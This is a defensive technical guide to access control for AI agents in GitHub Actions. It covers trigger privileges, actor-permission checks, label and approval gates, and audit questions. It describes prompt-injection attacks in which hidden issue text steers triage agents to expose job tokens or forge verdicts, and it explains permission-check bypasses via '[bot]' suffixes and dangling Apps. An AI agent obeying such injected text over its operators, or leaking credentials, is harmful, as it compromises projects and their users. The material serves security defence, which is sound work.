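# Access control for AI agents in CI workflows: actor checks, maintainer labels, approval gates and least-privilege tokens

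## How an AI agent comes to run inside a CI system

Continuous integration (CI) means building and testing each proposed change to a shared code base on a server before anyone merges it. Projects also use GitHub Actions, the CI system built into the code-hosting service GitHub, to sort bug reports, post comments and publish releases. Many projects now give part of this work to an AI agent, a large language model that can use tools. The agent reads text from the repository, decides what to do next, and may edit files, run shell commands or call GitHub's programming interface.

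Projects already commonly run AI agents in CI. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, collected 13,392 automation files from 10,792 repositories that call AI-assisted components, and Anthropic's claude-code-action appeared in 5,212 of them. Much of the text these agents read comes from people the maintainers don't know. Whether that is a problem depends on what the agent can access when it reads the text, which depends on how the CI system starts the run and what it passes to the agent.

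### One run, from event to credentials

Suppose a project wants an agent to label new bug reports. A maintainer (a person trusted with write access or more) adds a workflow to the repository. A workflow is a file in `.github/workflows/` that lists which events start which jobs. An event is something that happens in the repository, such as a push of new code, a comment or a new issue, and some events have several activity types. Here the maintainer would choose the event `issues` with the type `opened`. Listing more types can start several runs for one issue. In an example from GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, a workflow that lists both `opened` and `labeled` runs three times when someone opens an issue with two labels.

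When somebody opens an issue, GitHub starts a run of the workflow. The run consists of one or more jobs, and each job runs on a machine called a runner. A job is a sequence of steps. Each step either executes shell commands or calls an action, a reusable package of automation that somebody else may have written. A job can pass results to a later job.

The steps of a job can use the event's data, the job token and any stored secrets that the workflow passes in. The event's data includes the title and body of the issue exactly as its author typed them. The job token (`GITHUB_TOKEN`) is a short-lived credential that lets the steps act on the repository within its permissions, for example to add a label or push a commit. The secrets are stored by the maintainers and might include the password to a package registry or the key to a model provider's service.

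The agent runs as a step in such a job. It usually comes as an action with a prompt field, such as claude-code-action, OpenAI's codex-action or Google's run-gemini-cli, though some workflows start the agent's command-line program from a shell step. The maintainer writes the task in the prompt, and the workflow adds the issue's title and body. Wang and colleagues point out that the agent may then inherit the job's files, token permissions and any outside credentials. A maintainer who only wants the agent to read bug reports may therefore also give it this access.

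An agent's actions can also trigger workflows. To prevent endless loops, GitHub doesn't start new runs for most events caused by a job token. For example, if the agent adds a label with the job token, workflows triggered by that label don't start, though they would if it used a personal access token stored as a secret. The `workflow_dispatch` and `repository_dispatch` events, which are meant for starting workflows on demand, are exceptions and always create runs. Opening or updating a pull request with the job token also creates runs, but they don't start until someone with write access approves them.

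### Roles, forks and three people who may differ

Access to a repository that belongs to an organisation comes in five roles. According to GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*, they run from least to most access as follows:

- Read: open issues, comment, submit reviews, and send pull requests from a fork.
- Triage: also apply and remove labels, and close or assign any issue or pull request.
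- Write: also push code, merge pull requests, create and run workflows, and manage the secrets that workflows use.
- Maintain: also manage the repository's less sensitive settings and push to protected branches.
- Admin: everything, including access rights, branch protection rules and deletion.

On a public repository, a person with no role can usually open issues, comment and propose code. "Outsider" here means any account without write access, including people the project knows and has given the triage role. People with that role can apply labels, so if a project has given it to anyone, a label doesn't prove that someone with write access has looked at the issue. Similarly, anyone with read access can submit a review, but where a project requires reviews, only approvals from people with at least write access count.

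An outsider who wants to change the code works in a fork, which is a copy of the repository under their own account. They then open a pull request, which asks the maintainers to merge the changes into the original repository, which GitHub calls the base repository. The outsider fully controls the fork and can keep pushing commits to the pull request while it is open.

Every run involves three roles, which may belong to different people. The actor is the account whose action started the run. The author wrote the text that the agent reads. The owner of the code controls the branch that the code comes from (GitHub's "code owners" feature is different and concerns required reviewers). If an outsider opens a pull request from a fork and a maintainer comments on it to ask the agent for a review, the maintainer is the actor. A check on the actor therefore passes, even though the outsider wrote the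 description and owns all the code that the agent is about to read.

### What authority each trigger carries

A run's trigger, the event that starts it, largely determines which credentials the run receives. The table compares the triggers that outsiders can most easily set off in a public repository.

| Trigger | What starts the run | Source of the workflow file | Job token and secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
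| `pull_request`, from a fork | Someone opens or updates a pull request | The pull request's merge commit | Read-only token, no secrets |
| `pull_request_target` | The same | The base repository's default branch | The base repository's token and secrets |
| `issues` | Someone opens, edits or labels an issue | The default branch | The base repository's token and secrets |
| `issue_comment` | Someone comments on an issue or a pull request | The default branch | The base repository's token and secrets |
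| `workflow_run` | Another workflow starts or finishes | The default branch | The base repository's token and secrets |

GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains why the first row differs from the others. A `pull_request` run takes even its workflow file from the merge commit, a trial merge of the proposed changes into the base. For a pull request from a fork, the outsider controls that commit and could rewrite the workflow, so GitHub makes the token read-only and withholds the secrets. A pull request from a branch inside the repository has no such limits, since only people with write access can create one.

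In the other rows, the workflow file comes from the default branch, which only trusted people can change, so GitHub grants the run the authority of the base repository. What the job token can do still depends on the permissions that the maintainers set. Until 8 December 2025, however, a `pull_request_target` run took its file from the branch that the pull request targeted, so a flawed workflow could still run from an old branch after the maintainers had fixed it in the default branch. Since then, GitHub has always used the default branch, as described in its *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025).

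Agents tend to end up in the lower rows of the table. An agent step normally needs a key for its model provider, which the maintainers store as a secret, and a `pull_request` run from a fork receives no secrets. Anyone who wants an agent to review outsiders' code therefore tends to choose a more privileged trigger. The `issues` trigger has no restricted variant, so the run has the base repository's authority even if a day-old account opened the issue.

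### The pwn request

Mixing outsiders' contributions with privileged runs was dangerous before AI agents. The classic example is the "pwn request", in which a run with secrets or a powerful token executes code from an outsider's pull request. It typically begins when a maintainer wants to test pull requests from forks, but the tests need a password to a private registry, which `pull_request` does not supply. The maintainer switches to `pull_request_target`, but the run then tests the default branch instead of the proposed change, so the maintainer sets the checkout step to fetch the pull request's code.

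Fetching the code is harmless until the workflow builds or tests it. Build scripts, test files, dependencies and configuration files can all contain commands, which then run with the base repository's credentials. GitHub Security Lab notes that leaving all secrets out of the workflow does not help, because the job token is still in the runner's memory and the checkout step also saves a copy to disk by default.

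The same team describes three repairs. The simplest is to return to `pull_request` when the job needs neither secrets nor write access. If the job needs either, the maintainer can split it into two workflows. The first, triggered by `pull_request`, builds the untrusted code without privileges and saves the results to a file. The second, triggered by `workflow_run`, reads that file and posts the outcome with full privileges. GitHub (2020) introduced the `workflow_run` trigger for this kind of use. The split is safe only if the second workflow treats the file as data and never runs anything in it.

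The remaining repair, which the label gate developed from, is to run the privileged workflow only if the pull request carries a label such as "safe to test", indicating that a trusted person has looked at the code. GitHub Security Lab recommends this only as a temporary measure, partly because reviewers make mistakes and partly because the outsider can push new commits after the label is added but before the run starts. Approval gates apply the same idea at a different point, by pausing a run until a named person approves it. GitHub also has a built-in approval for pull requests from forks, but its stated purpose is to stop strangers from using up computing time, and it doesn't protect workflows triggered by `pull_request_target`, which run without it.

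Attackers still use pwn requests. The Japanese trade press article *GitHubに広範なサプライチェーン攻撃 500以上の不正PRで認証情報取得に成功した例も* (三木, 2026) describes a campaign that began in March 2026 and sent more than 500 malicious pull requests to projects that use `pull_request_target`. The security company Wiz put the success rate below 10%, and most of the targets had safeguards and were not harmed. But a rate just under 10% would still mean close to fifty successes, and each attempt takes very little effort.

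GitHub has responded by changing its defaults. Its standard checkout action now refuses the most common form of the mistake, except in runs that start from `issue_comment` (GitHub, 2026). From 2 December, GitHub will also block the `pull_request_target` event in all public repositories unless the owners have a policy that explicitly allows it (GitHub, *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). It first planned the block for 2 November, then added two short trial periods so that maintainers could find the workflows that would stop. Private repositories keep the old behaviour. The block will have at most a partial effect on agents because it does not cover `issues` or `issue_comment`.

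### Steering by text alone

Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the agent follows as if it were an instruction from its operator. It is possible because a language model receives the operator's task and the material to be worked on as one body of text. The model has to infer which parts are instructions, and it can get this wrong. A warning in the prompt to ignore such attempts does not create a boundary, because the warning is only more text in the same input. Wang and colleagues therefore counted only controls outside the model, such as a check on the sender or a maintainer's approval, when they judged whether a workflow was protected.

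Under the older rule for privileged runs, a run could safely handle a stranger's pull request as long as it never executed the contents. GitHub Security Lab's examples of safe handling were comparing two versions of the code and searching the source for a word. This rule is not enough when the run uses an agent. If an agent with a shell and a write token replaces the search command, the job still executes none of the stranger's code, but the stranger's words can influence which commands the agent runs. Those words can be in a code comment or in the body of an issue, which contains no code and which nobody would have thought to sandbox.

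Flawed workflows can look ordinary, as did one that sorted issues in the repository of OpenAI's Codex tool. In a simplified version, one job put the issue's title and body in the agent's prompt and asked for suitable labels, and a second job applied whatever labels the agent returned. Wang and colleagues see two weaknesses in this design. The issue's text could steer the agent's use of tools in the first job, and it could also shape the agent's answer, which a conventional script in the second job trusted. Fairly simple repairs are to restrict who can start the agent, give it only the tools the task needs, and have the second job accept only labels from a fixed list.

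An injected instruction can only make the agent use abilities it already has, so a model that only returns text for a human to read can do little damage. An agent with broad abilities can cause harm well beyond its own run. The same paper cites a case, analysed by the security company Snyk under the name Clinejection, in which text in an issue ultimately led to the unauthorised publication of a software package. The effect passed from the agent's run to the release workflow through a build cache. Keeping release jobs away from any cache that an exposed agent can write to would have blocked that route.

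Wang and colleagues ran an automated analysis over their 13,392 workflows, which flagged 519 potential vulnerabilities. They confirmed 496 of these as exploitable under their assumptions, chiefly that the attacker is an outsider who can open issues, comment or send pull requests. They gave priority to reporting 187 previously unknown cases. Maintainers responded to 26 of these reports and accepted or fixed 24. The low response reflects how projects handle security reports more than it reflects on the findings, but most of the 496 cases still rest on the researchers' judgement alone.

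### Four questions to ask of any agentic workflow

An agentic workflow is one in which an AI agent reads repository content and can use tools. Prompt instructions cannot be relied on to keep the agent on task, so controls outside the agent have to determine who may start the run, what the agent may read and do, and who must approve its changes before they take effect.

An organisation can settle some of these questions for all its repositories at once. GitHub (2026), for instance, now lets it restrict which accounts and events may start workflows, so a mistake in one file matters less. But whoever writes the workflow settles most of them. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the issue labeller described above, which read whatever that stranger had written. It could use the agent's tools and change the issue's labels, and nobody had to approve this. That may be tolerable if the job can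 only add one of ten harmless labels, but if its token can push code, any stranger could try to change the project.

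## Working out what a workflow needs to have gated

A workflow needs a gate when an outsider can both influence the run, by either starting it or writing text that the agent reads, and use it to change state or disclose private data. An agent that runs every Monday, reads only files that maintainers wrote and reports to a private channel needs no gate, because an outsider can't influence it.

State means anything that outlasts the run, such as a label, a comment, a branch, a build cache or a published package. Private data includes the credentials on the runner as well as any code or discussion that the public can't see.

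Either ability is enough to meet the first half of the test. If the agent reads an outsider's text, someone else can start the run. An outsider who can only start the run still decides when and how often the agent acts, and the project pays for the model each time. Wang and colleagues use a narrower test, counting a workflow as guarded if a check keeps outsiders from starting the agent. This works for scanning thousands of files, but it misses cases where a maintainer starts the agent on an outsider's text.

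### Two example workflows

TRIAGE sorts new issues in a public repository. It starts when anyone opens an issue, and it puts the issue's title and body in the agent's prompt. The agent picks one of five labels (bug, feature, question, documentation or other), and a second job adds that label to the issue.

FIX writes code when a maintainer asks for a fix in an issue comment. The comment starts the agent, which reads the issue and the discussion below it, edits files, runs the tests, pushes a new branch and opens a pull request.

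We assume the maintainers wrote both workflows in a hurry. Each agent has a shell, and each job token can write to issues, code and pull requests. FIX starts on any comment that contains the right command, whoever wrote it.

### Who can start the run

The auditor begins with the triggers in the workflow file and notes the least trusted account that can set off each one. TRIAGE must be open to anyone with a GitHub account because it exists to sort strangers' reports, so it has to be protected in some other way. Anyone can also start FIX, since the `issue_comment` trigger fires whether or not the commenter is a maintainer, but the maintainers can restrict it without defeating its purpose.

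What a workflow needs to have gated can depend on the settings of the agent's action. In December 2025, the security company Aikido published Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, an early report on flawed agentic workflows. It notes that claude-code-action and codex-action by default run only for people with write access. A maintainer can undo this default with one line in the workflow file, because each action has a setting that admits everyone when its value is a wildcard.

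A schedule can also start a run. One of Google's published example workflows for its Gemini agent collected open issues on a schedule and prompted the agent to label them. Nobody had to trigger it, but it still met the exposure condition because anyone could write an issue for it to collect.

### Whose text reaches the agent

Some of the text is easy to find because the workflow file inserts it into the prompt. The list includes titles, bodies and comments, as well as branch names and commit messages, which outsiders choose in their forks. A workflow may also use one short expression to insert the whole event record, which includes all of these fields.

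The agent can fetch more text with its tools. Wang and colleagues recommend putting only the issue's number in the prompt and letting the agent retrieve the content through a restricted command. This separates the maintainers' instructions from the outsider's text in the workflow file, but the text still reaches the model. In Daelman's tests of workflows that opened claude-code-action to everyone, an attacker could almost always obtain a privileged job token, even if the agent had fetched the text itself. The list should therefore include everything the agent can fetch. For FIX, that means every comment under the issue and any other issue the agent reads.

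A maintainer who reads an issue in a browser may not see all of it, because GitHub doesn't display HTML comments. An agent that receives the raw text does read them. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes an issue opened in the Gemini CLI repository in July 2026 that looked like an ordinary bug report about API keys. Hidden text in the issue tried to make the project's duplicate-finding agent expose the job token. A maintainer who read such an issue and then asked FIX to deal with it would have judged it without seeing all the text the agent received.

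### What the run can change or reveal

Whether an outsider's text matters depends on what the agent can access. Besides the repository's files, a runner may hold the job token, cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages and keys for outside services (Microsoft, 2026). The auditor needs to check the job token's permissions, the secrets the workflow passes to each step, and the agent's tools.

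An agent's commands and credentials have to be considered together, as Daelman's main case illustrates. The triage agent in the Gemini CLI repository could run only a few commands, which let it print text and view, edit or comment on issues. It also had a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a job token with write access to issues and pull requests. Anyone can read a public issue, so the agent could publish these secrets by editing one. The maintainers had passed the issue's text through environment variables, a standard precaution that stops a shell from executing it. This doesn't prevent prompt injection, because the model still reads the text.

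Aikido reproduced the flaw in a private copy with test credentials, and Google fixed it within four days of the report. Aikido, which sells a scanner for such flaws, also claimed that at least five Fortune 500 companies had them but named none, so the Gemini CLI case is the report's firmest evidence. Daelman's first recommendation is to restrict the agent's tools and, in particular, not let it write to issues or pull requests.

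### Which later steps use the agent's output

Even an agent without tools can cause changes if a script acts on what it returns. The auditor has to follow the output through job results, files and comments to the last step that uses it. In Google's scheduled example, the agent returned issue numbers and labels for each, and a second job applied the labels. The workflow checked the labels but not whether each number belonged to an issue the agent had been asked to sort. Text in one issue could therefore change the labels on another issue or a pull request. Google has corrected the example, but Wang and colleagues found more than 100 workflows that had adopted it or a close variant. TRIAGE avoids this mistake if its second job takes the issue number from the event instead of the agent.

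Output from one run can also become input to another. Nakibly and Babo found 178 projects that use hidden comments in issues and pull requests to direct or coordinate their own agents. Across 10 of these projects, 47 of these markers recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a bypassed check. Anyone who can comment can type the same marker, so the program that reads it has to check who posted it. Nakibly and Babo did not examine whether the programs do this, and they saw no attack that copied a marker already in use.

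For the hurried versions of TRIAGE and FIX, the audit gives these answers:

| Question | TRIAGE | FIX |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start the run? | Anyone who opens an issue | Anyone who comments, though only maintainers should |
| Whose text does the agent read? | The issue's author | The issue's author and everyone who commented |
| What can the run change or reveal? | Issues, code and pull requests; the job token and the model key | The same |
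| What uses the output? | The job that adds the label | The tests that run on the new branch, and the maintainers who review it |

Both workflows meet the exposure condition, but TRIAGE has far more access than its task requires. It only needs to add one label, so the maintainers could remove almost everything else in its third row without any loss. FIX does need to write code. Restricting FIX to maintainers would correct the first row but not the second, because strangers would still have written much of what the agent reads.

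### Prompt-to-agent and prompt-to-script

Wang and colleagues describe two ways an outsider's text can affect a workflow. In the prompt-to-agent pattern, the text steers the agent's use of its own tools. In the prompt-to-script pattern, the text influences the agent's output, which a later script acts on. A prompt-to-script flaw can occur without an agent, in a workflow whose model only returns text.

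The Codex issue labeller described earlier had both flaws. People without write access could start it because the maintainers had set codex-action's `allow-users` option to a wildcard.

The prompt-to-agent path ends in the first job, where the agent could use any tools and credentials the action gave it. The prompt-to-script path continues into the second job. The action saved the model's last message as an output called `final-message`, which the first job passed on as its list of labels. A shell script in the second job then added each label with GitHub's command-line tool. In the simplified version that Wang and colleagues print, nothing checks the labels against a permitted set, so an outsider could influence a change to the repository even if the agent had no tools.

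Taking away the agent's shell would leave the labels open to influence, and limiting the agent to a fixed list of labels would leave its tools exposed. Letting only maintainers start the run would keep outsiders away from both, but it would also leave strangers' issues unsorted, and the maintainers wanted those issues sorted.

A wrong label is usually a nuisance, but it becomes serious if another workflow treats it as a maintainer's decision. Other prompt-to-script flaws are serious on their own. GitHub's own template for summarising new issues inserted the model's summary directly into a shell command, so the shell could run part of the summary as a command. GitHub fixed the template in late February 2026 by passing the summary as a variable. Existing copies don't update automatically, and Wang and colleagues found the old version in 93 of the workflows their analysis flagged.

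### Why a warning in the prompt is not a gate

Many of the vulnerable workflows relied on a sentence in the prompt telling the agent to ignore injected commands. Whether that warning works depends on what the outsider writes, and they can reword the issue as often as they like. A gate has to give the same result whatever the outsider writes, as a check of the sender's permissions does.

Models resist many attacks, but the choice of model matters. Nakibly and Babo replayed 43 attacks from GitHub against five models, outside any live repository, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them, or about eight. A project might well pick a small, cheap model to sort issues, and nobody can tell from a workflow file how a model will respond to the next stranger's text.

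None of the attacks worked once the researchers removed HTML comments from the text. This was certain in advance, because they had collected only attacks hidden in HTML comments. Removing the comments is still worthwhile because the maintainer and the agent then read nearly the same text, but an attacker can always write the instruction in plain view.

### Attacks on public repositories

In March 2026 OpenSSF (2026), an open-source security foundation, warned that an automated campaign called hackerbot-claw was scanning public repositories for insecure workflows and had already compromised several well-known projects. The campaign looked for privileged triggers, code from forks, unvalidated input and missing authorisation checks. An audit of the workflow file would reveal all of these.

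Nakibly and Babo measured how often people aim hidden text at AI agents. They searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub doesn't display, used language models to screen it, and reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand. They found 2,281 texts addressed to AI agents. Two thirds were projects' messages to their own agents, and only 43 were attacks, about one in 3.3 million items searched.

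The attacks are rare, but the attackers chose their targets with some care. Of the 43 attacks, 39 were in issues, and 24 addressed a particular agent that the project ran, most often one that sorts issues. Nine named tools or output fields from the target's own workflow, which suggests that the attacker had read the workflow file. Nineteen attacks tried to steal secrets, and another eight tried to forge the agent's verdict, for instance to get an issue past a check. Two of the attempts to steal secrets, in April 2026, addressed the labelling agent in the Codex repository. These are all counts of attempts, whether or not the agent obeyed.

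The true number of attacks is higher because the researchers left out instructions in visible text. For comments and for the months before June 2026, they also relied on an archive that captured only part of GitHub's activity.

The developer blog rulestack reported in November 2026 that Radware, the security company where Nakibly and Babo work, had found 83 hidden commands aimed at CI in 61 repositories. In their paper, Nakibly and Babo counted 43 attacks in 32 repositories. They set aside another 30 texts that targeted workflows without an AI agent, but adding these gives only 73, so the two counts must rest on different definitions or data. The paper is the better source because Nakibly and Babo explain their rules and publish every case.

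### How many workflows are exposed

Wang and colleagues first collected 1,033 ready-made actions that people use to build agentic workflows, mostly from the AI category of GitHub's marketplace. They had a language model extract each action's inputs, outputs and access controls. In a random sample of 100 actions, the model's answers matched the researchers' own in 95.9% of the fields. Only 21 of the 1,033 actions offered any control over who may call them. That somewhat overstates the gap, because 301 of the actions don't use a language model. Still, of the ten most widely used actions, only claude-code-action and codex-action had such a control.

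The researchers then traced outsiders' text through the 13,392 workflows that use these actions. Before accounting for access checks, they found 881 in which the text could reach an agent's prompt or a script that acts on a model's answer. An effective guard blocked the path in 362 of these (41%). The other 519 are the flagged cases, and the researchers confirmed 496 of them.

Of the 881 workflows, 362 had an effective guard. The action supplied one in 335 workflows, and only 56 workflows had one of their own (29 had both). These counts may overstate how well the workflows were protected, because a guard only had to keep outsiders from starting the agent to count as effective. Some of the 362 may resemble FIX with a maintainer check, where strangers still write much of the text.

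The outsider's text came from the title or body of an issue in 429 of the 496 confirmed cases (86.5%), from pull request text in 50, and from comments in 24. The prompt-to-script pattern appeared in 419 cases and the prompt-to-agent pattern in 103, and 26 cases showed both. Four other scanners missed all 419 prompt-to-script cases. Others had already reported 153 of the flaws, which were still unfixed when Wang and colleagues looked.

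GitHub's ai-inference action dominates these results, with 393 of the confirmed cases, although only 795 of the workflows use it. It passes a prompt to a model and returns the answer, and has no control over who may call it. Claude-code-action appears in 5,212 workflows and accounts for 13 cases. Its default of running only for people with write access probably explains part of the difference. How much is unclear, because many projects use ai-inference to summarise or sort strangers' issues, and dozens of them had copied the same faulty template.

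## Checking who triggered the run

An actor-permission check looks up the repository permissions of the account that triggered a run, and stops the run before the agent starts if those permissions are insufficient. FIX needs this check, but TRIAGE can't use it in the same way because it has to stay open to strangers.

### What each test proves

The most direct test is to request the account's permission on the repository from GitHub at `/repos/{owner}/{repo}/collaborators/{username}/permission`. The response has a `permission` field whose value is `admin`, `write`, `read` or `none`. According to the API description published by AprovanLabs, the value is `write` for the maintain role and `read` for the triage role. This suits FIX, because a check that accepts `admin` and `write` admits people who can push code and rejects those who can only triage. Comparing the field with `maintain` never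 produces a match, and VOVELEE (2025) proposed removing `maintain` from one project's code because it invited confusion. A workflow that has to distinguish triagers from readers can use the `role_name` field, which gives the actual role.

The workflow looks up the user's access on every run, so someone who loses write access fails the check the next time they trigger it. GitHub counts organisation members with access through a team as collaborators, so the lookup covers them as well as people the project invited individually.

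A simpler test uses `author_association`, a field in the event data that gives the relationship of an issue or comment's author to the repository. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* recommends it for comment triggers when the agent's action has no check of its own. The test accepts `OWNER`, `MEMBER` and `COLLABORATOR`. It needs no request to GitHub and can go in the job's `if` condition, so the runner doesn't start for anyone else.

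But the field is weaker evidence of a person's access than the permission lookup. `MEMBER` means that the person belongs to the organisation that owns the repository, and a large company may have thousands of members who can only read that repository. `COLLABORATOR` covers people with any role, including read and triage. `CONTRIBUTOR` means that the project once accepted a commit from the person, even if it only corrected a typo, so FIX's condition shouldn't include it. According to a comment in *Claude Code Review*, a workflow in the router-firmware project OpenWrt, the workflow runs for users with write access, but the condition below accepts the three associations that Wiz lists. This may do no harm if OpenWrt gives membership only to people who can push code, but the condition doesn't enforce that.

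The association also describes the author of a particular text, such as an issue or comment, who may not be the actor. A comment event includes one association for the comment's author and another for the issue's author. If FIX checked the issue author's association, any stranger could start it by commenting on an issue that a maintainer had opened.

A fixed allowlist in the workflow file names the accounts that may start the agent. It suits a project where only one or two people should have that access, but it checks only the username. Somebody has to remember to remove people who leave. GitHub also lets others claim a username that its holder has given up, so an old entry could eventually let a stranger start the agent.

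Checking team membership makes sense if FIX should be open to a core team rather than everyone with write access. Membership doesn't guarantee write access, since the team might have only read access to the repository. The job token can't look up an organisation's teams, so the workflow needs another credential, which then has to be protected from the agent. For most projects, the permission lookup is enough.

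GitHub can also check the actor before a run begins. In June 2026 it opened a public preview of rules that list who may trigger workflows, by username, repository role or App. The rules also cover Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating dependencies, and Copilot, its coding assistant. Normally everyone with write access can trigger workflows, but an actor rule can prevent this while still letting them push code. GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* describes an evaluate mode, which shows what a rule would block without blocking it. Administrators apply the rules to repositories rather than single workflow files, so a rule strict enough for FIX would probably also stop TRIAGE if both are in the same repository.

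### A check for FIX

The following configuration makes the permission lookup the first step of FIX's job. It omits the job token's permissions, which need separate limits.

```yaml
on:
  issue_comment:
    types: [created]

jobs:
  fix:
    if: github.event.issue.pull_request == null && startsWith(github.event.comment.body, '/fix')
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - name: Check who started the run
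        env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
          ACTOR: ${{ github.actor }}
          RERUN_BY: ${{ github.triggering_actor }}
        run: |
          for account in "$ACTOR" "$RERUN_BY"; do
            level=$(gh api "repos/$GITHUB_REPOSITORY/collaborators/$account/permission" --jq .permission)
            case "$level" in
              admin|write) echo "$account may start FIX" ;;
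              *) echo "$account may not start FIX"; exit 1 ;;
            esac
          done
      # the checkout and agent steps follow here
```

The `if` line keeps the job from starting on unrelated comments, but it doesn't restrict who can trigger it, since anyone can type `/fix`. The script looks up two accounts because the person who re-runs a workflow may not be the one who started it. On an original run, both accounts are the same.

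The script stops the job if the request fails or returns anything other than `admin` or `write`. GitHub then skips the later steps, except any with a condition such as `always()` that makes them run after a failure. The check is in the same job as the agent because GitHub lets people re-run a single job. If the check were in an earlier job, re-running only the agent's job would reuse the old result.

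### Checks that come with the agent

Some agent actions make this test themselves. Of the widely used AI actions Wiz reviewed, only claude-code-action and codex-action had a permission check. Wiz lists five without one, including Google's run-gemini-cli, GitHub's ai-inference and Anthropic's claude-code-security-review, so a maintainer can't assume that all of one vendor's actions check permissions. Without a check in the action, who can start the agent depends only on the trigger. Besides the triggers discussed earlier, Wiz warns about discussions, discussion comments and review comments on pull requests. Outsiders can set these off too, and the resulting runs have access to secrets.

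GitHub Agentic Workflows is a GitHub tool that turns a Markdown task description, with settings at the top, into an ordinary workflow file. The table compares its `roles` setting with the built-in checks of three actions.

| Tool | Who may start the agent by default | Setting that admits more people | Setting that admits bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-code-action | People with write access | `allowed_non_write_users` | `allowed_bots` |
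| codex-action | People with write access | `allow-users` | `allow-bots`, `allow-bot-users` |
| run-gemini-cli | Anyone who can set off the trigger | None needed | None needed |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | People with the write, maintain or admin role | `roles` | `bots` |

Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* describes two checks, which apply whether the agent answers a mention or follows a prompt in the workflow file. On issue and pull request events, the actor must have write access. On every event, the actor must be a person or a bot that the maintainers have listed in `allowed_bots`. A maintainer who lists people in `allowed_non_write_users` also has to supply a token for the run, because the action would otherwise use the token of Anthropic's GitHub App, which can write to code and workflow files.

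Scheduled runs skip the write-access check because no user caused the event, but they still have to pass the test for a human actor. GitHub attributes a scheduled run to an account, usually the one that last changed the schedule. If that account is a bot, the run fails until someone adds the bot to the allowlist.

For codex-action, OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* advises maintainers to list any additional trusted accounts by name. The `allow-bots` setting has changed meaning. According to an earlier description in OpenAI's *codex-action*, it let any App or bot account bypass the write-access check, though it was off by default. In OpenAI's *Security*, it covers only `github-actions[bot]`, the account behind the job token. Maintainers list other bots in `allow-bot-users`, which doesn't accept a wildcard.

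Google revised its Gemini tools in April 2026 after a flaw rated 10.0, the highest severity score, according to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026). The new version is stricter about which folders and tools the agent trusts. The advisory, which Miggo's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* reproduces, tells maintainers to decide whether a workflow's inputs come from trusted people, but does not mention checking the actor. Anyone using run-gemini-cli for a workflow like FIX should therefore add a lookup of the actor's permissions.

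GitHub Agentic Workflows checks the actor's role in a separate stage before the agent starts, according to GitHub's description of the architecture. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* confirms that the actor needs write access or higher by default. A maintainer can restrict this to `[admin, maintainer]` or open it to everyone with `roles: all`, which GitHub Next, the company's research group, marks with a warning. The `bots` setting lets named bots start the workflow regardless of their role, according to *GitHub Agentic Workflows*, an instruction file for the tool.

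### The Claude Code Action flaw

A built-in check can be wrong. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes how strangers could pass the check in claude-code-action. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, published it on 1 June 2026, after Anthropic fixed the flaw.

The function `checkWritePermissions` was supposed to admit only actors with write or admin permission, but it approved any actor whose name ended in `[bot]` without looking up the actor's permission. GitHub adds this suffix to the account names of GitHub Apps, which are programs that people install on repositories and that have their own credentials.

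This isn't reasonable, because Apps that the repository's administrators never installed can also start a run. Anyone can register an App and install it on a repository of their own. The App can then open issues and pull requests in any public repository, as any user can, and the resulting event names the App as the actor. The suffix therefore proves that the account belongs to an App, but not that the project has any reason to trust it.

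Whether this mattered depended on the action's mode. In tag mode, where the agent waits for someone to mention it, the action also ran `checkHumanActor`, which checks with GitHub whether the account belongs to a person. In agent mode, where the agent follows a prompt in the workflow file, the action skipped this check. The documentation didn't mention this difference. As early as November 2025, Anthropic's *Security* said that bots couldn't trigger the action by default, and a maintainer who tested this in tag mode would have found it to be true.

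RyotaK showed that, once past the check, an outsider's text could make the agent expose runner credentials sufficient to obtain a token for Anthropic's App, with write access to code, issues, pull requests and workflow files. The action's own repository used a similar agent-mode workflow, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached the projects that depend on it. RyotaK says the flaw could compromise any repository that uses the action, but a direct attack required a public repository with an agent-mode workflow triggered by an event that an App can cause. Other projects were at risk only if the action itself was compromised. RyotaK made a test commit to demonstrate the flaw and reports no attack that used it, though attackers did exploit variants of a related misconfiguration.

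Anthropic fixed the bypass on 16 January 2026, four days after RyotaK reported it, by running `checkHumanActor` in agent mode too. According to a comment in the new code, the check is meant to prevent loops started by bots. Anthropic may have left it out of agent mode because it thought of the check only as protection against loops. Fixes for related weaknesses followed until April, and RyotaK says version 1.0.94 contains the fixes. Anthropic rated the vulnerabilities 7.8 out of 10 on the CVSS v4.0 severity scale.

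A separate permission lookup in the workflow, like the one in FIX, would have stopped the unknown App because it makes no exception for the suffix. This is a good reason to keep the lookup even when the action has its own check. Projects that pin the action to an exact version have to update it themselves to receive such repairs.

### Bots that share a name or act for others

Wiz found a related bypass in claude-code-action and codex-action. Both actions reject bots by default, but maintainers can admit them by setting `allowed_bots: "*"` in claude-code-action or `allow-bots: true` in codex-action. These settings also admitted Apps that the project had not installed, so maintainers who enabled them for their own automation opened the workflow to anyone who registered an App.

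Naming a single bot in claude-code-action was safer but still left a gap, because the action compared only names. If an allowed App no longer existed, or never had, someone else could register an App under that name. Wiz calls these "Dangling GitHub Apps". Comparing permanent numeric IDs would avoid the problem. GitHub Agentic Workflows already does this for forks, and GitHub's *Triggers* explains that comparing repository IDs keeps the check reliable when someone renames a repository.

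An outsider can trigger a workflow that checks whether the actor is Dependabot. Wiz found that maintainers allow Dependabot specifically more often than they allow all bots. An outsider can prompt Dependabot to act on a pull request, and the resulting event lists Dependabot as the actor, even though the outsider caused it and may have written the content. The code-analysis company SonarSource warns against such checks on `pull_request_target` for the same reason. A workflow that needs to know who opened a pull request should read the author from the event's data, not from `github.actor`.

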